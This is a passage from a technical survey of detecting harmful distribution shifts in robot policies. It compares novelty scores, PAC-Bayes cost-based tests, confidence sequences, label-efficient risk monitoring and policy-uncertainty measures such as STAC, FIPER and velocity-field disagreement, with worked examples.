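Some policies choose from a fixed list of options, like Farid and colleagues' drone with its recorded manoeuvres. The network gives each option k a raw number aₖ, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of them:

MSP(o) = maxₖ exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The intuition is that a network should clearly favour one option on familiar inputs and spread its probability more evenly on novel ones, so a low top probability counts as a sign of novelty.

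*MaxLogit* is the largest raw number, before the softmax:

MaxLogit(o) = maxₖ aₖ

The intuition behind MaxLogit is that an unfamiliar input tends to activate every option weakly, which the softmax can hide. Suppose the logits for three manoeuvres are 5, 1 and 1 in a familiar room, and 2, −2 and −2 in a novel one. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the maximum probability is 96% in both rooms, but MaxLogit falls from 5 to 2.

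Neither score works for a policy that outputs exact positions, such as the mug policy. Farid and colleagues mention this as a limitation of many detectors from image classification. But some newer policies, such as OpenVLA, generate movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text, so a detector could compute both scores for each token.

### What the scores leave out

Many of these scores depend on the policy, so it would be wrong to describe generic detectors as looking only at the scene.

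| Score | What it measures | Part of the policy it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, Richter and Roy | Pixels | None |
| Reconstruction error, Chen and colleagues | Pixels that influenced the steering | The whole network |
| Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour, PCA-kmeans | Embedding | The encoder |
| Flow likelihood and logpZO, Xu and colleagues | Embedding and robot position | The encoder |
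| RND, Römer and colleagues (2025) | Embedding | The encoder |
| RND, Xu and colleagues | Embedding, robot position and planned actions | The encoder and the output |
| Maximum softmax probability, MaxLogit | Output | The whole network |

A detector that works on the encoder's embeddings can react less to some harmless novelty. If the encoder discards the table's colour, the detector will hardly react to a green cloth, while one that works on pixels may react strongly. Chen, Yoon and Shao, in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, call their approach task-aware because it draws on what the prediction model has learned.

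But none of the formulas accounts for how well the robot performs the task. The score can therefore rise when a change does not affect the outcome, and it can stay low when a wet mug slips from the gripper.

A score can also give the most weight to features that carry little information about the task. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes responded more to simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than to the camera images.

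### What calibration guarantees

The guarantee of conformal calibration applies to novelty scores as it does to any other. For a tolerated false-alarm rate α and a new successful run from the same conditions as the calibration runs,

P(the score exceeds the threshold at any moment of the run) ≤ α

Xu and colleagues, Römer and colleagues (2025) and Park and colleagues all rely on a guarantee of this form, which does not extend to novel conditions. When Xu and colleagues started real robots from unfamiliar conditions, some detectors flagged nearly all of the successful runs.

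The guarantee requires separate runs for fitting the score and for setting the threshold. Römer and colleagues used the same runs for both and report that this worked well in their experiments. However, a predictor network may make smaller errors on the runs it was fitted to than on new ones, which would make the threshold too low and cause extra false alarms even in familiar conditions.

The threshold must also account for the whole run. Römer and colleagues tested one threshold that is set separately at each moment, at a high percentile of the calibration scores, and they note that their guarantee does not apply to it. If 5% of successful runs exceeded the threshold at any given moment, and a run had 20 independent moments, 64% of successful runs would trigger at least one alarm. Scores at neighbouring moments are similar in practice, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still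 be well above 5%. Their combined detector, which uses RND and a measure of uncertainty about the action, still had its best overall results with this threshold, because it caught more failures and did so earlier.

Richter and Roy's 99th-percentile threshold has the same limitation. It applies to single images, so about 1% of familiar images would exceed it. At ten images per second, a 30-second drive through a familiar hallway would produce about three alarms. This is tolerable if the robot only slows down at each alarm, but not if it has to stop and wait for a person.

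The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the detector will flag novelty. A change that the sensors don't record, such as the wind in Farid and colleagues' drone test, cannot raise the score directly.

A detector that scores one observation at a time can miss a harmful shift even when the sensors record everything relevant. Suppose half of the training mugs stood on the left of the table, where the arm drops 2% of them, and half stood on the right, where it drops 18%. The overall failure rate is 10%. In a kitchen where every mug stands on the right, the rate rises to 18%, although each image looks like those in the training data.

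## The view that only a rise in the policy's cost deserves an alarm

In the kitchen where every mug stands on the right, no single image looks unusual, but the arm drops 18% of the mugs instead of 10%. Anyone who counted dropped mugs for long enough would notice the increase. Farid and colleagues built their detector on such counts. It compares the average cost of recent runs with a limit on the expected cost in training, without using the robot's sensor data.

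The case for this view is that the detector measures the same quantity that defines a harmful shift. A green cloth under the mug cannot set it off unless the arm also drops more mugs, whether because of the cloth or by bad luck. Podkopaev and Ramdas add that, in practice, needless alarms cause delays and can make a model much more expensive to deploy. The main drawback is that the alarm comes only after runs have failed.

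### A limit on the cost in training

The average cost over the training environments makes a policy look better than it is, because the policy was trained to do well in those environments. *PAC-Bayes* theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") corrects for this by giving an upper limit on the policy's expected cost that holds with high probability. The procedure has four steps.

1. Before looking at the training environments, choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies, called the *prior*.
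2. Train on a set S of m environments. Training turns the prior into another distribution P, the *posterior*, which favours policies with low cost.
3. Draw a single policy π from P and keep it for deployment.
4. Compute the limit C̄ = C(π, S) + √R, where

R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected cost C(π, D) is no higher than C̄.

C(π, S) is the average cost over the training environments, and √R is the correction. D₂(P‖P₀), the Rényi divergence, measures how far training moved the posterior from the prior. It is 0 if the two are identical and grows as the posterior concentrates on policies that were unlikely under the prior. Policies selected this narrowly may suit only the training environments, so the correction is larger. The logarithm also increases the correction as δ shrinks, which is when the bound must hold with higher confidence.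 Because R is divided by 2m, the correction shrinks with more training environments, and four times as many roughly halve it.

Older PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average cost of policies drawn from P. To compare that average with deployment, the robot would have to try many policies in every new environment, but it runs only one policy, once in each. Farid and colleagues therefore use a *derandomized* bound, which holds for the single policy drawn in step 3.

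Training minimises C̄, so it balances a lower training cost against a larger correction. For the mug arm, most of the network stayed fixed, and the prior and posterior covered only ten numbers that the network takes as input along with the depth map. With 500 mugs and δ = 0.01, the published limit is 0.1.

That figure cannot come from the formula above, because with these values the logarithm alone makes √R at least 0.14. It presumably comes from the tighter inequality that the proof uses to derive the formula. That inequality allows a limit of 0.1 if the arm failed on fewer than 3% of the training mugs.

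### Two tests and three verdicts

At deployment, the robot runs the policy once in each of n new environments, S′, and averages the costs to get C(π, S′). An average above C̄ may still be due to chance, so both of the paper's tests allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent costs between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds the expected cost by τ or more is at most exp(−2nτ²).

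The *p-value test* begins by supposing that the shift is harmless. The expected cost is then no higher than in training, and so no higher than C̄ if the PAC-Bayes bound holds. The p-value is the chance of an average cost at least as high as the observed one under this supposition. It satisfies

p ≤ exp(−2nτ²), with τ = max{C(π, S′) − C̄, 0}.

If this bound is at most a preset level α, such as 0.05, the test classifies the new environments as out of distribution in the cost-based sense.

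The *confidence-interval test* estimates how much the expected cost has risen at the least:

ΔC = C(π, S′) − γ − C̄, with γ = √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n)).

The allowance γ accounts for the new runs having high costs by chance, and δ′ is the accepted risk that γ is too small. With probability at least 1 − δ − δ′, the expected cost has risen by at least ΔC. The test flags a shift if ΔC is above 0.

Suppose the mug arm, with its limit of 0.1, fails in three of four attempts. The average cost is 0.75, so τ is 0.65 and the p-value bound is exp(−2 × 4 × 0.65²), or about 0.034. With δ′ = 0.04, γ is about 0.634, so ΔC is about 0.016. Both tests flag a shift. The table gives results for other counts.

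| Failures | Runs | Average cost | p-value bound | ΔC | Tests that declare a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.039 | 0.003 | Both |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.146 | −0.166 | Neither |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.034 | 0.016 | Both |
| 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.165 | −0.101 | Neither |
| 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.041 | −0.001 | p-value only |
| 20 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.135 | −0.027 | Neither |
| 30 | 150 | 0.20 | 0.0498 | −0.004 | p-value only |

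Large rises in cost show up within a few runs, but small ones take much longer to detect. If the arm's average cost is 0.2, twice the limit, the p-value test needs about 150 runs. In the kitchen with the mugs on the right, where the average is 0.18, it would need about 235.

The two tests use the same rule with slightly different settings. Each flags a shift when the average cost exceeds C̄ by more than √(ln(1/x) / (2n)), where x is α for the p-value test and δ′ for the confidence-interval test. With α = 0.05 and δ′ = 0.04, the p-value test needs a slightly smaller excess, which may explain why Farid and colleagues found that it performed marginally better.

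Each test also has a counterpart that can declare the environments within distribution. It checks whether the new average cost is far enough below a lower limit on the training cost, C(π, S) − √R. If it is unclear whether the cost has risen, the verdict is "unknown". The paper proves that a test can never return both definite verdicts at once.

A verdict of "within distribution" is very hard for a good policy to reach. The mug arm's lower limit is below 0.1, so even an unbroken series of successes would have to last more than 150 runs for the p-value test and more than 161 for the confidence-interval test. An operator who let the arm work only after that verdict would wait a long time.

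Some harmful shifts also go undetected. If a new kitchen raises the arm's true failure rate from 3% in training to 9%, the arm drops three times as many mugs, but the average still settles below the limit of 0.1. More runs would not trigger an alarm. Only a tighter limit would, and setting one requires more training environments.

### Bowls and misplaced mugs

The grasping experiments tried the detector on a change of object and a change of position. When bowls replaced the mugs, both of the detector's tests detected a shift after four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm. Neither test detected a shift for new mugs from the training distribution.

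The hardware figure does not quite fit a limit of 0.1. According to the table, two failures in a row would already have triggered both tests, and two failures in three attempts would have triggered neither. If the limit were about 0.14 or a little more, three failures in a row would give a first alarm at the third attempt. Whichever limit applied, bowls were an easy case, because failures at nearly every attempt trigger an alarm almost immediately.

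The cost rose more gradually when Farid and colleagues widened the area where the mugs stood from the 10 cm used in training, up to 50 cm on the real arm. For each width, they drew 20 sets of ten mugs in simulation and used ten mugs on the real arm. The evidence for a shift grew steadily with the width in both cases. The tests detected a shift at 40 cm and 50 cm in simulation, but only at 50 cm on the real arm.

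The shifts at the smaller widths may still have been harmful, even though they raised no alarm. With ten attempts and a limit of 0.1, even the p-value test declares a shift only if at least five attempts fail. An arm that dropped four mugs in ten would get the verdict "unknown", although most owners would find it too unreliable to keep using.

An experiment on the real drone had the same outcome. With narrower gaps between the obstacles, ten flights gave a p-value bound of up to 0.19 and a ΔC of −0.11, so neither test declared a shift. These figures imply that the average cost was about 0.29 above the limit. If the average had stayed at that level, the p-value test would have needed about 18 flights to declare a shift. The tests correctly raised no alarm when there were fewer obstacles and the task was easier. They also raised none when the drone moved from simulation to hardware.

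### What the error rates guarantee

The confidence-interval test has a guaranteed false-positive rate of at most δ + δ′, which is 5% for δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04. The paper's introduction describes this rate as the probability that the detector declares a shift when the environments are within distribution. The proof supports that reading, because an alarm under a harmless shift requires either that the training limit is wrong, which has a probability of at most δ, or that the new runs have unusually high costs by chance, which has a probability of at most δ′. The same reasoning gives the p-value test a limit of α + δ, or 6%, although Farid and colleagues claim guaranteed rates only for the confidence-interval test.

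A later remark in the paper restates the guarantee differently, saying that when the detector declares a shift, the probability that the environments are within distribution is at most δ + δ′. This would bound the probability that an alarm is false, which does not follow from the theorem.

Suppose a manufacturer sells the arm to 1,000 households, and the shift is harmful in 20 of them. If the detector raises an alarm in 5% of the 980 harmless cases and 80% of the harmful ones, it raises 49 false alarms and 16 correct ones. About three in four alarms are false, even though the detector meets its guarantee. How much an owner can trust an alarm depends on how common harmful shifts are, which the theorem does not cover.

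All 1,000 arms share one policy and one training limit, so the 1% risk that the limit is wrong applies to all of them at once. If the limit is too low, false alarms could be frequent in every household. If it is correct, each harmless household has at most a 4% chance of a false alarm from unlucky runs.

The guarantee on the false-negative rate is also narrow, because it limits only how often the detector declares a harmful shift "within distribution". A verdict of "unknown" does not count as an error, so a false-negative rate of 5% does not mean that the detector catches 95% of harmful shifts. For the drone among the narrower gaps, for example, the detector returned "unknown".

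Engineers can reduce the number of undecided cases by permitting more errors. In the simulated drone experiments, each decision was based on ten flights. At a permitted false-positive rate of 5%, the average cost had to exceed the limit by about 0.40 before the confidence-interval test declared a shift. At 40% it had to exceed the limit by about 0.22, and at 90% by about 0.08. Farid and colleagues suggest permitting a false-positive rate of 90% and a false-negative rate of 10% when wrongly declaring a harmful shift harmless would be dangerous. The actual error rates in their simulations stayed below the permitted ones, and at 5% neither test made a false declaration in their main experiment.

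### Watching the cost over time

These error rates assume that someone fixes the number of runs in advance and applies the test once. An operator would more likely check after every run and stop at the first alarm, which creates many more chances for a false alarm. Farid and colleagues plotted their results after each bowl, and they leave monitoring a continuing stream of environments to future work.

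Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem with simulated data. They drew streams of up to 1,000 values, each 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise 0, and computed a standard lower confidence limit on the average with a 10% error rate. When they checked the limit once per stream, it was wrong about as often as intended. When they recomputed it after every value, it was soon wrong at least once in more than 10% of the streams. Dividing the 10% among all the checks solves this but loosens the limits, so real changes take longer to detect.

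Their own method uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. For a robot, it would work as follows.

1. After training, run the policy in fresh environments from the training distribution and compute an upper confidence limit U on its expected cost, with an error probability δ₁.
2. During deployment, update a lower confidence limit Lₜ on the expected cost after each run t. The whole series L₁, L₂, … has an error probability δ₂.
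3. Raise an alarm as soon as Lₜ > U + ε, where ε is the user's tolerance for a rise in cost.

If the shift raises the policy's cost by no more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂, however long the robot runs and however often someone checks. The method requires the fresh runs in step 1 but no special training procedure.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a network trained to read clean images of handwritten digits. They gave the network distorted images in batches of 50, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only moving the digit to a different part of the image was consistently harmful, although to a person this arguably looks like the least harmful distortion. For a different network, they added fog to photographs at three levels, and only the heaviest was consistently harmful. A detector of visible change would have had no basis for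 distinguishing the consistently harmful distortions from the others.

Conditions may also keep changing during deployment, as when daylight fades. The method then tracks the *running risk*, the average expected cost over all runs so far, so a long good record can hide a recent deterioration. Suppose an arm works for 1,000 runs with a failure rate of 10%, and then the rate jumps to 40%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the running risk first exceeds the 15% threshold after another 200 runs, in which the arm drops about 80 mugs. The alarm comes even later, because Lₜ lies below the observed average.

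In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) detect changes that occur partway through a stream of observations. They compute one series of intervals for the average from the first observation forwards and another from the latest observation backwards. Without a change, both series should contain the same true average. After a change, the forward series starts from the old average and the backward series from the new one, and the detector raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. The general form would also flag an improvement, but the paper includes a version for harmful shifts.

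Faster detection comes with a weaker guarantee. Shekhar and Ramdas guarantee that the first false alarm comes after at least 1/(2α) observations on average, but they don't limit the chance of ever raising one. With α = 0.001, an arm that lifts 100 mugs a day would go at least five days on average before a false alarm. Their simpler detector keeps the chance of even one false alarm below α, but they could not limit its average delay, which tends to grow the longer the system has already been running. A detector that quickly catches a sudden deterioration in a robot that works for years will therefore probably raise an occasional false alarm.

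### When few outcomes are known

All of these methods require the outcome of each run or prediction. In machine learning the correct answer is called a *label*, and it can be slow or expensive to obtain. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the outcome with a prediction of it. They train a second model, the *error estimator*, to predict the size of the main model's error from its input. Using labelled data from before deployment, they choose the threshold on the estimated error that best separates large true errors from small ones, while allowing at most 20% of the inputs above it to be false discoveries (inputs whose true error was small). During deployment, the method tracks the share of inputs above the threshold and raises an alarm when that share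 has clearly risen.

The estimator does not have to be accurate, because it only has to rank most inputs correctly. In tests with artificial shifts on four tabular datasets, including ones on house prices and bicycle rentals, the estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. The method still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average estimated error detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. On US census data, where the shifts were natural differences between states and years, the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but just 1.9% of its alarms were false.

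The guarantee against false alarms requires that the share of inputs that look error-prone to the estimator but turn out fine be no higher during deployment than it was before. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their data. For a robot, a harmless change of appearance could violate it badly. An estimator that has never received an image of a green cloth may predict failure for every mug on one, and the method would then raise an alarm even though the arm lifts them all. Without access to outcomes, a detector designed to measure cost can make the same mistake as a novelty detector.

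Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid the assumption by requiring a few true labels at every step. A second model labels the remaining examples, and the true labels correct its bias. The estimated risk is

η × (average loss on the unchecked examples, by automatic label)
+ (average loss on the checked examples, by true label)
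− η × (average loss on the checked examples, by automatic label),

where η sets how much weight the automatic labels get. Suppose a robot wipes tables, and a camera program judges whether each table is clean. The program reports 20% failures among 150 wipes that nobody inspected. A person inspects another ten and finds three failures, of which the program reported only one. With η = 1, the estimate is 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.40. On average the estimate is correct however poor the program is, as long as η depends only on earlier data. A poor program makes the estimate noisier, so an alarm takes longer.

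In their experiments, each step brought one example with a true label and 15 without. On a stream of increasingly noisy images, the risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which used only the true labels, raised one at about step 800. A third method, which used no true labels, raised no alarm in the period studied. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the first two methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. The automatic labels therefore shortened the delay, but most of it remained. The image and language experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have lengthened the delays.

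### Which assumptions a robot meets

None of the three papers on saving labels or detecting sudden changes includes a test on a robot, and Zhang and colleagues mention robotics only as an example and a direction for future work. Some of the methods' assumptions carry over easily to robots, such as the requirement that cost be bounded, which any cost between 0 and 1 meets. Many robots can also measure their own cost as soon as a run ends. An arm can check with a camera or a force sensor whether it is holding the mug, and a drone with a depth sensor can record how close it came to an obstacle. These robots have a label for every run, so methods that save labels are of little use for them. Those methods matter more for tasks whose outcome is harder to measure, such as wiping a table.

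Independence between runs is harder to satisfy. The tests of Farid and colleagues assume that each run is drawn independently from the deployment distribution. Ten attempts in one kitchen share a lamp, a table and perhaps a mug, so they are good evidence about that kitchen but not about kitchens in general. An arm that knocks a mug over may also make its next attempt harder. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows the distribution to change from one run to the next but still requires the runs to be independent.

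The policy must also stay the same. An engineer who retrains it after an alarm needs to set a new limit on its cost and restart the count of runs.

Most current manipulation policies learn from demonstrations and have no PAC-Bayes bound. Fresh runs from the training distribution can provide a bound on the expected cost instead, but they take robot time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 50 fresh runs give a bound 0.21 above the observed average cost at 99% confidence, and 500 runs reduce the gap to 0.07. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that account for the variance of the costs can be much tighter, which helps most when a policy almost always succeeds.

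## The view that the policy's own uncertainty shows which shifts matter

On a third view, a shift matters when it makes the policy's choice of action uncertain. The robot can carry on if its plan for lifting a mug is as definite on a green cloth as on the bare table, but it should stop if the policy produces many incompatible plans for the same image. By contrast, a detector that counts failures cannot react until the arm has dropped some mugs, and a novelty detector may react to the cloth even when it makes no difference to the task.

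A robot can check its policy's uncertainty while it works, sometimes before it makes a wrong movement. The check needs a few successful runs to set a threshold, but no failed runs and no measure of how well the task went. Römer and colleagues (2025) also argue that a detector that uses only observations can miss early warnings, because the policy's actions determine what happens next.

This view requires a way to measure the policy's uncertainty. One method compares the policy's plans at successive moments, another measures how much its possible plans vary at a single moment, and a third compares the outputs of two copies of the policy.

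### Several right ways to act

The obvious measure is the variance of the policy's actions. Many newer policies choose actions partly at random, so a detector can sample a batch of plans for the same image and compute how much they vary. This measure is unreliable when a task has several right answers, because the plans can differ even if all of them would work.

Suppose people demonstrated how to drive round an obstacle, and half passed 35 cm to the left of its centre and half 35 cm to the right. A policy that has learned this well produces both routes, and the standard deviation of its sideways position is 35 cm. After a harmful shift, the policy scatters its plans evenly between 20 cm left and 20 cm right, and many of them hit the obstacle. The standard deviation falls to about 12 cm, so by this measure the policy has become more certain, although it drives worse.

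Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, express the problem as a sum of two kinds of uncertainty:

Var(a | x) = E[Var(a | x, θ)] + Var[E(a | x, θ)]

Here a is the action, x the observation and θ the weights of the policy's network. The outer average and variance are taken over the weights that are plausible given the training data. The first term, *aleatoric* uncertainty, is the variation in a single policy's actions, such as going left or right around the obstacle. The second, *epistemic* uncertainty, is the disagreement between plausible policies about the average action. More demonstrations reduce only the second. Unfamiliar conditions should raise the second term, but repeated sampling from one policy mainly measures the first.

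The evidence against plain variance is mixed. Agia found that it detected failures poorly when a robot had to push a T-shaped object into place, a task with many valid routes, because successful and failed runs both had high variance. It caught only 26% of the failures when two mobile robots had to close a box. But Lee and Har found that its performance varied widely between groups of tasks when they tested it on π0.5, a vision-language-action model, in simulation with objects in new positions. Its *AUROC*, the probability that a random failed run has a higher score than a random successful one (0.5 is no better than guessing), was 0.94 in a group that emphasised spatial relationships, 0.85 in one that emphasised task goals, and 0.48 in one that emphasised interactions with objects.

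### Comparing successive plans

Most of these policies plan further ahead than they act. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans the next 16. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses this overlap to compute a score called *STAC* (statistical measures of temporal action consistency).

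1. Each time the policy plans, draw a batch of plans instead of one.
2. From the old batch and the new one, keep only the movements in the overlap.
3. Compute a statistical distance D between the two batches. It is near 0 if both could have come from the same distribution.
4. Add this distance to all the earlier ones in the run: η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ.
5. Raise an alarm as soon as η exceeds a threshold, which comes from the totals that successful runs reached by their end.

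The reasoning is that a working policy may plan to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but should not keep switching sides. The detector compares batches of plans because a single old plan might go left and a single new one right by chance, even if the policy's distribution has not changed. Agia also tried a version based on the smallest distance between individual plans, and it did worse than the other detectors.

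On the T-pushing task, STAC was the only detector with a balanced accuracy above 90%. In the box-closing task, Agia changed the size of the boxes, which reduced the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. Under this shift, STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs. The low rate of false alarms is good evidence for the view, since the boxes in the successful runs were also new to the policy. Detectors based on embedding similarity treated unusual boxes as failures even when the policy succeeded.

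Römer and colleagues (2025) found two weaknesses in STAC. The first appears when a policy commits to one route. While the robot is still far from the obstacle, its batch of plans contains both routes, and a moment later it contains only the left one. The distance between the two batches is large, although nothing has gone wrong.

The second comes from adding up distances over the whole run. A successful run ends when the task is done, but a failed run often continues until time runs out. If a successful run takes 30 rounds of planning and a failed one takes 60, the failed run can reach twice the total even if its plans are just as consistent. Römer and colleagues observed that cumulative scores did much better on tasks where failed runs lasted longer, and concluded that such scores detect failures mainly by the length of the run.

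When Römer and colleagues ran STAC on T-pushing data from Agia and colleagues, its balanced accuracy was only 71%. They seem to have summed its distances over a limited window instead of the whole run, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

### Measuring how scattered the plans are

Römer and colleagues (2025) replace variance with entropy, which depends on how many options the plans are spread over, not on how far apart those options are. In the obstacle example, we can divide the sideways position into bins 10 cm wide and let p be the share of plans in each bin. The entropy is then −Σ p log₂ p. The good policy's plans split evenly between two bins, one on each side of the obstacle, so the entropy is 1 bit. The bad policy's plans spread evenly over four bins, which gives 2 bits. Unlike variance, entropy correctly ranks the bad policy as more uncertain.

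Their *action-chunk entropy* (a chunk is a planned sequence of movements) works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of plans for the current observation.
2. For each future moment in the plans, collect the positions where the gripper would be and sort them into bins.
3. Compute the entropy for each moment separately.
4. Add up the entropies over all the moments in the plan.

Treating the moments separately is a compromise, made because estimating the entropy of whole plans would take far too many samples. The number of combinations of positions grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The score also covers only where the gripper should go, so it would not directly measure uncertainty about when to close it.

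Entropy handles the moment of commitment better than STAC. The robot's plans form two tight clusters before it commits and one afterwards, so entropy is low both times. It rises only when the plans no longer cluster tightly, which according to Römer and colleagues should not happen in a task that people perform in a few distinct ways. The method therefore depends on the right actions falling into a few distinct groups. If a cup can stand anywhere on a large tray, a competent policy may also have high entropy, and the threshold has to allow for that.

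### Requiring novelty as well

Entropy can also rise briefly in a successful run, for example where the demonstrators were inconsistent. Römer and colleagues (2025) therefore combined it with a novelty score, computed by random network distillation, in a detector called *FIPER*. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent moments and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It therefore raises no alarm for a single odd image, or for a long series of them if the policy's plans remain definite.

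The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks. Two were the block-sorting and T-pushing tasks. In the other three, a simulated arm stacked three blocks, a real arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape, and a real mobile robot pushed a chair to a target. They created unfamiliar conditions by changing block sizes and target positions, twisting the rope or turning the chair.

The FIPER paper first compares average scores for successful and failed runs in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. A useful predictor of failure should score failed runs in familiar conditions higher than successful runs in unfamiliar ones. Both of FIPER's scores did so, with a clear gap. The gap was larger for entropy than for STAC or another action-based score.

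However, scores based on actions generally differed less between successes and failures than scores based on observations did. Römer and colleagues interpret this as showing that failures are harder to detect from a policy's outputs than from its inputs. This is some evidence against the view that uncertainty about the action is what matters. Average scores also do not reliably show how accurate individual alarms will be. The clustering method PCA-kmeans had a larger average gap between successes and failures but was a poor predictor.

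The table shows balanced accuracy at predicting failure. The last column gives whichever of the four earlier methods did best on that task.

| Task | FIPER | Entropy alone | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block sorting | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 (logpZO) |
| Block stacking | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 (PCA-kmeans) |
| T-pushing | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 (STAC) |
| Rope folding | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.67 (STAC) |
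| Chair pushing | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.92 (logpZO) |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 (logpZO) |

FIPER has the best average score but no clear lead on any of the three simulated tasks. Its average is high because it does reasonably well on every task, whereas logpZO, for example, scored only 0.55 on T-pushing. Adding the novelty score to entropy made almost no difference in simulation and helped most on the chair task.

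The averages also don't show that FIPER caught about 91% of the failures but raised false alarms in about 35% of the successful runs. For every method, the researchers chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across these same tasks, so a new user would probably get somewhat worse results with any of them.

### Comparing two copies of a policy

Neither STAC nor entropy measures epistemic uncertainty directly, since both rely on samples from one policy. Römer and colleagues (2026) compare two copies of the policy. Their method, *velocity-field disagreement* (VFD), applies to policies trained by flow matching, as most recent general-purpose policies are. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into a sequence of actions in small steps. At each step the network outputs a velocity, the direction and distance to move the unfinished sequence to make it more like the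 demonstrations.

The derivation starts from the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the average difference between the action distribution of one plausible policy and the average of all plausible policies. The measure of difference is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions. Nobody can train every plausible policy, so the researchers approximate the set with M copies. The uncertainty is then at most the average KL divergence over all pairs of copies:

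U(o) ≤ (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

Here o is the observation and pᵢ the distribution of actions that copy i produces for it. Computing these divergences directly would be far too slow. Römer and colleagues prove that, for flow-matching models of the usual kind, they depend only on the velocities:

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁(xₛ, o) − u₂(xₛ, o)‖² ds

In this formula, s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions), xₛ is the first model's unfinished action sequence at stage s, and u₁ and u₂ are the two models' velocities. The factor s/(1 − s) is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement over the last refinements counts most. The result is exact for ideal velocities and approximate for those of trained networks.

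In practice the method has five steps.

1. Take a pretrained policy and fine-tune it twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time.
2. During a run, draw random noise and let the first copy turn it into actions in ten steps.
3. At each step, compute the velocity that each copy gives for the same unfinished sequence, square the difference and multiply it by s/(1 − s).
4. Average over the steps and over a small batch of noise samples.
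5. Repeat with the second copy generating the actions, and average the two results.

A task with several right answers does not necessarily raise this score. If both copies have learned that half the routes go left and half go right, they give the same velocities for the same unfinished sequence, and the score is 0.

Römer and colleagues tested VFD on T-pushing, LIBERO-Plus and three tasks on a real arm. LIBERO-Plus alters simulated household tasks in seven ways, including changes to layout and camera viewpoint. The real tasks were placing a bowl on a plate, stacking a bowl on three others, and putting a Lego brick into a drawer and closing it. To create unfamiliar conditions on the real arm, they added objects to the background, such as fruit or a pan. They set the thresholds using 20 successful runs per task in simulation and ten on the real arm.

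VFD's balanced accuracy was 64% on T-pushing, 79% on LIBERO-Plus and 73% on the real tasks. Its average of 72% was 8 percentage points higher than that of logpZO, the best of the other methods. VFD raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs. Given its average balanced accuracy, this implies that it caught only about 63% of failures.

On the real tasks, the check added 89 milliseconds to each round of planning, making each round 1.53 times as long. Four copies raised the accuracy to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. The fastest version compares the policy with a copy whose weights have random noise added, so it needs no second trained copy. It added 29 milliseconds and was 68% accurate. That was still 14 to 25 points above STAC and action-chunk entropy on the same runs. Both did much worse here than in the earlier tests with policies trained for a single task.

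Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), an independent group, repeated part of this work in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They used VFD to rank ten simulated tasks by how uncertain the policy was at the start. Lower uncertainty went with higher success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.75, close to the 0.71 that Römer and colleagues had reported. But VFD had mostly identified the tasks the policy had not been trained on, and the number of training demonstrations for each task correlated more strongly with success, at 0.82.

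Within a single task, VFD barely predicted which starting situations would lead to failure, with an AUROC of 0.55. Entropy-based scores were near or below 0.5. This is partly because about 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated attempts from the same start, which no score computed from the first image could predict. Keller and colleagues did not test VFD as an alarm during these runs, so their result does not contradict the 72%. But it suggests that disagreement between copies is a poor way to decide beforehand whether a particular run is safe.

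They also compared VFD with a score that needs only one policy and effectively measures novelty, as the distance between the policy's embedding and the training embeddings. This score ranked tasks about as well as VFD and took up to about 50 times less computing time, so there was little evidence on these tasks that disagreement reveals more than unfamiliarity does.

### Building the check into the policy

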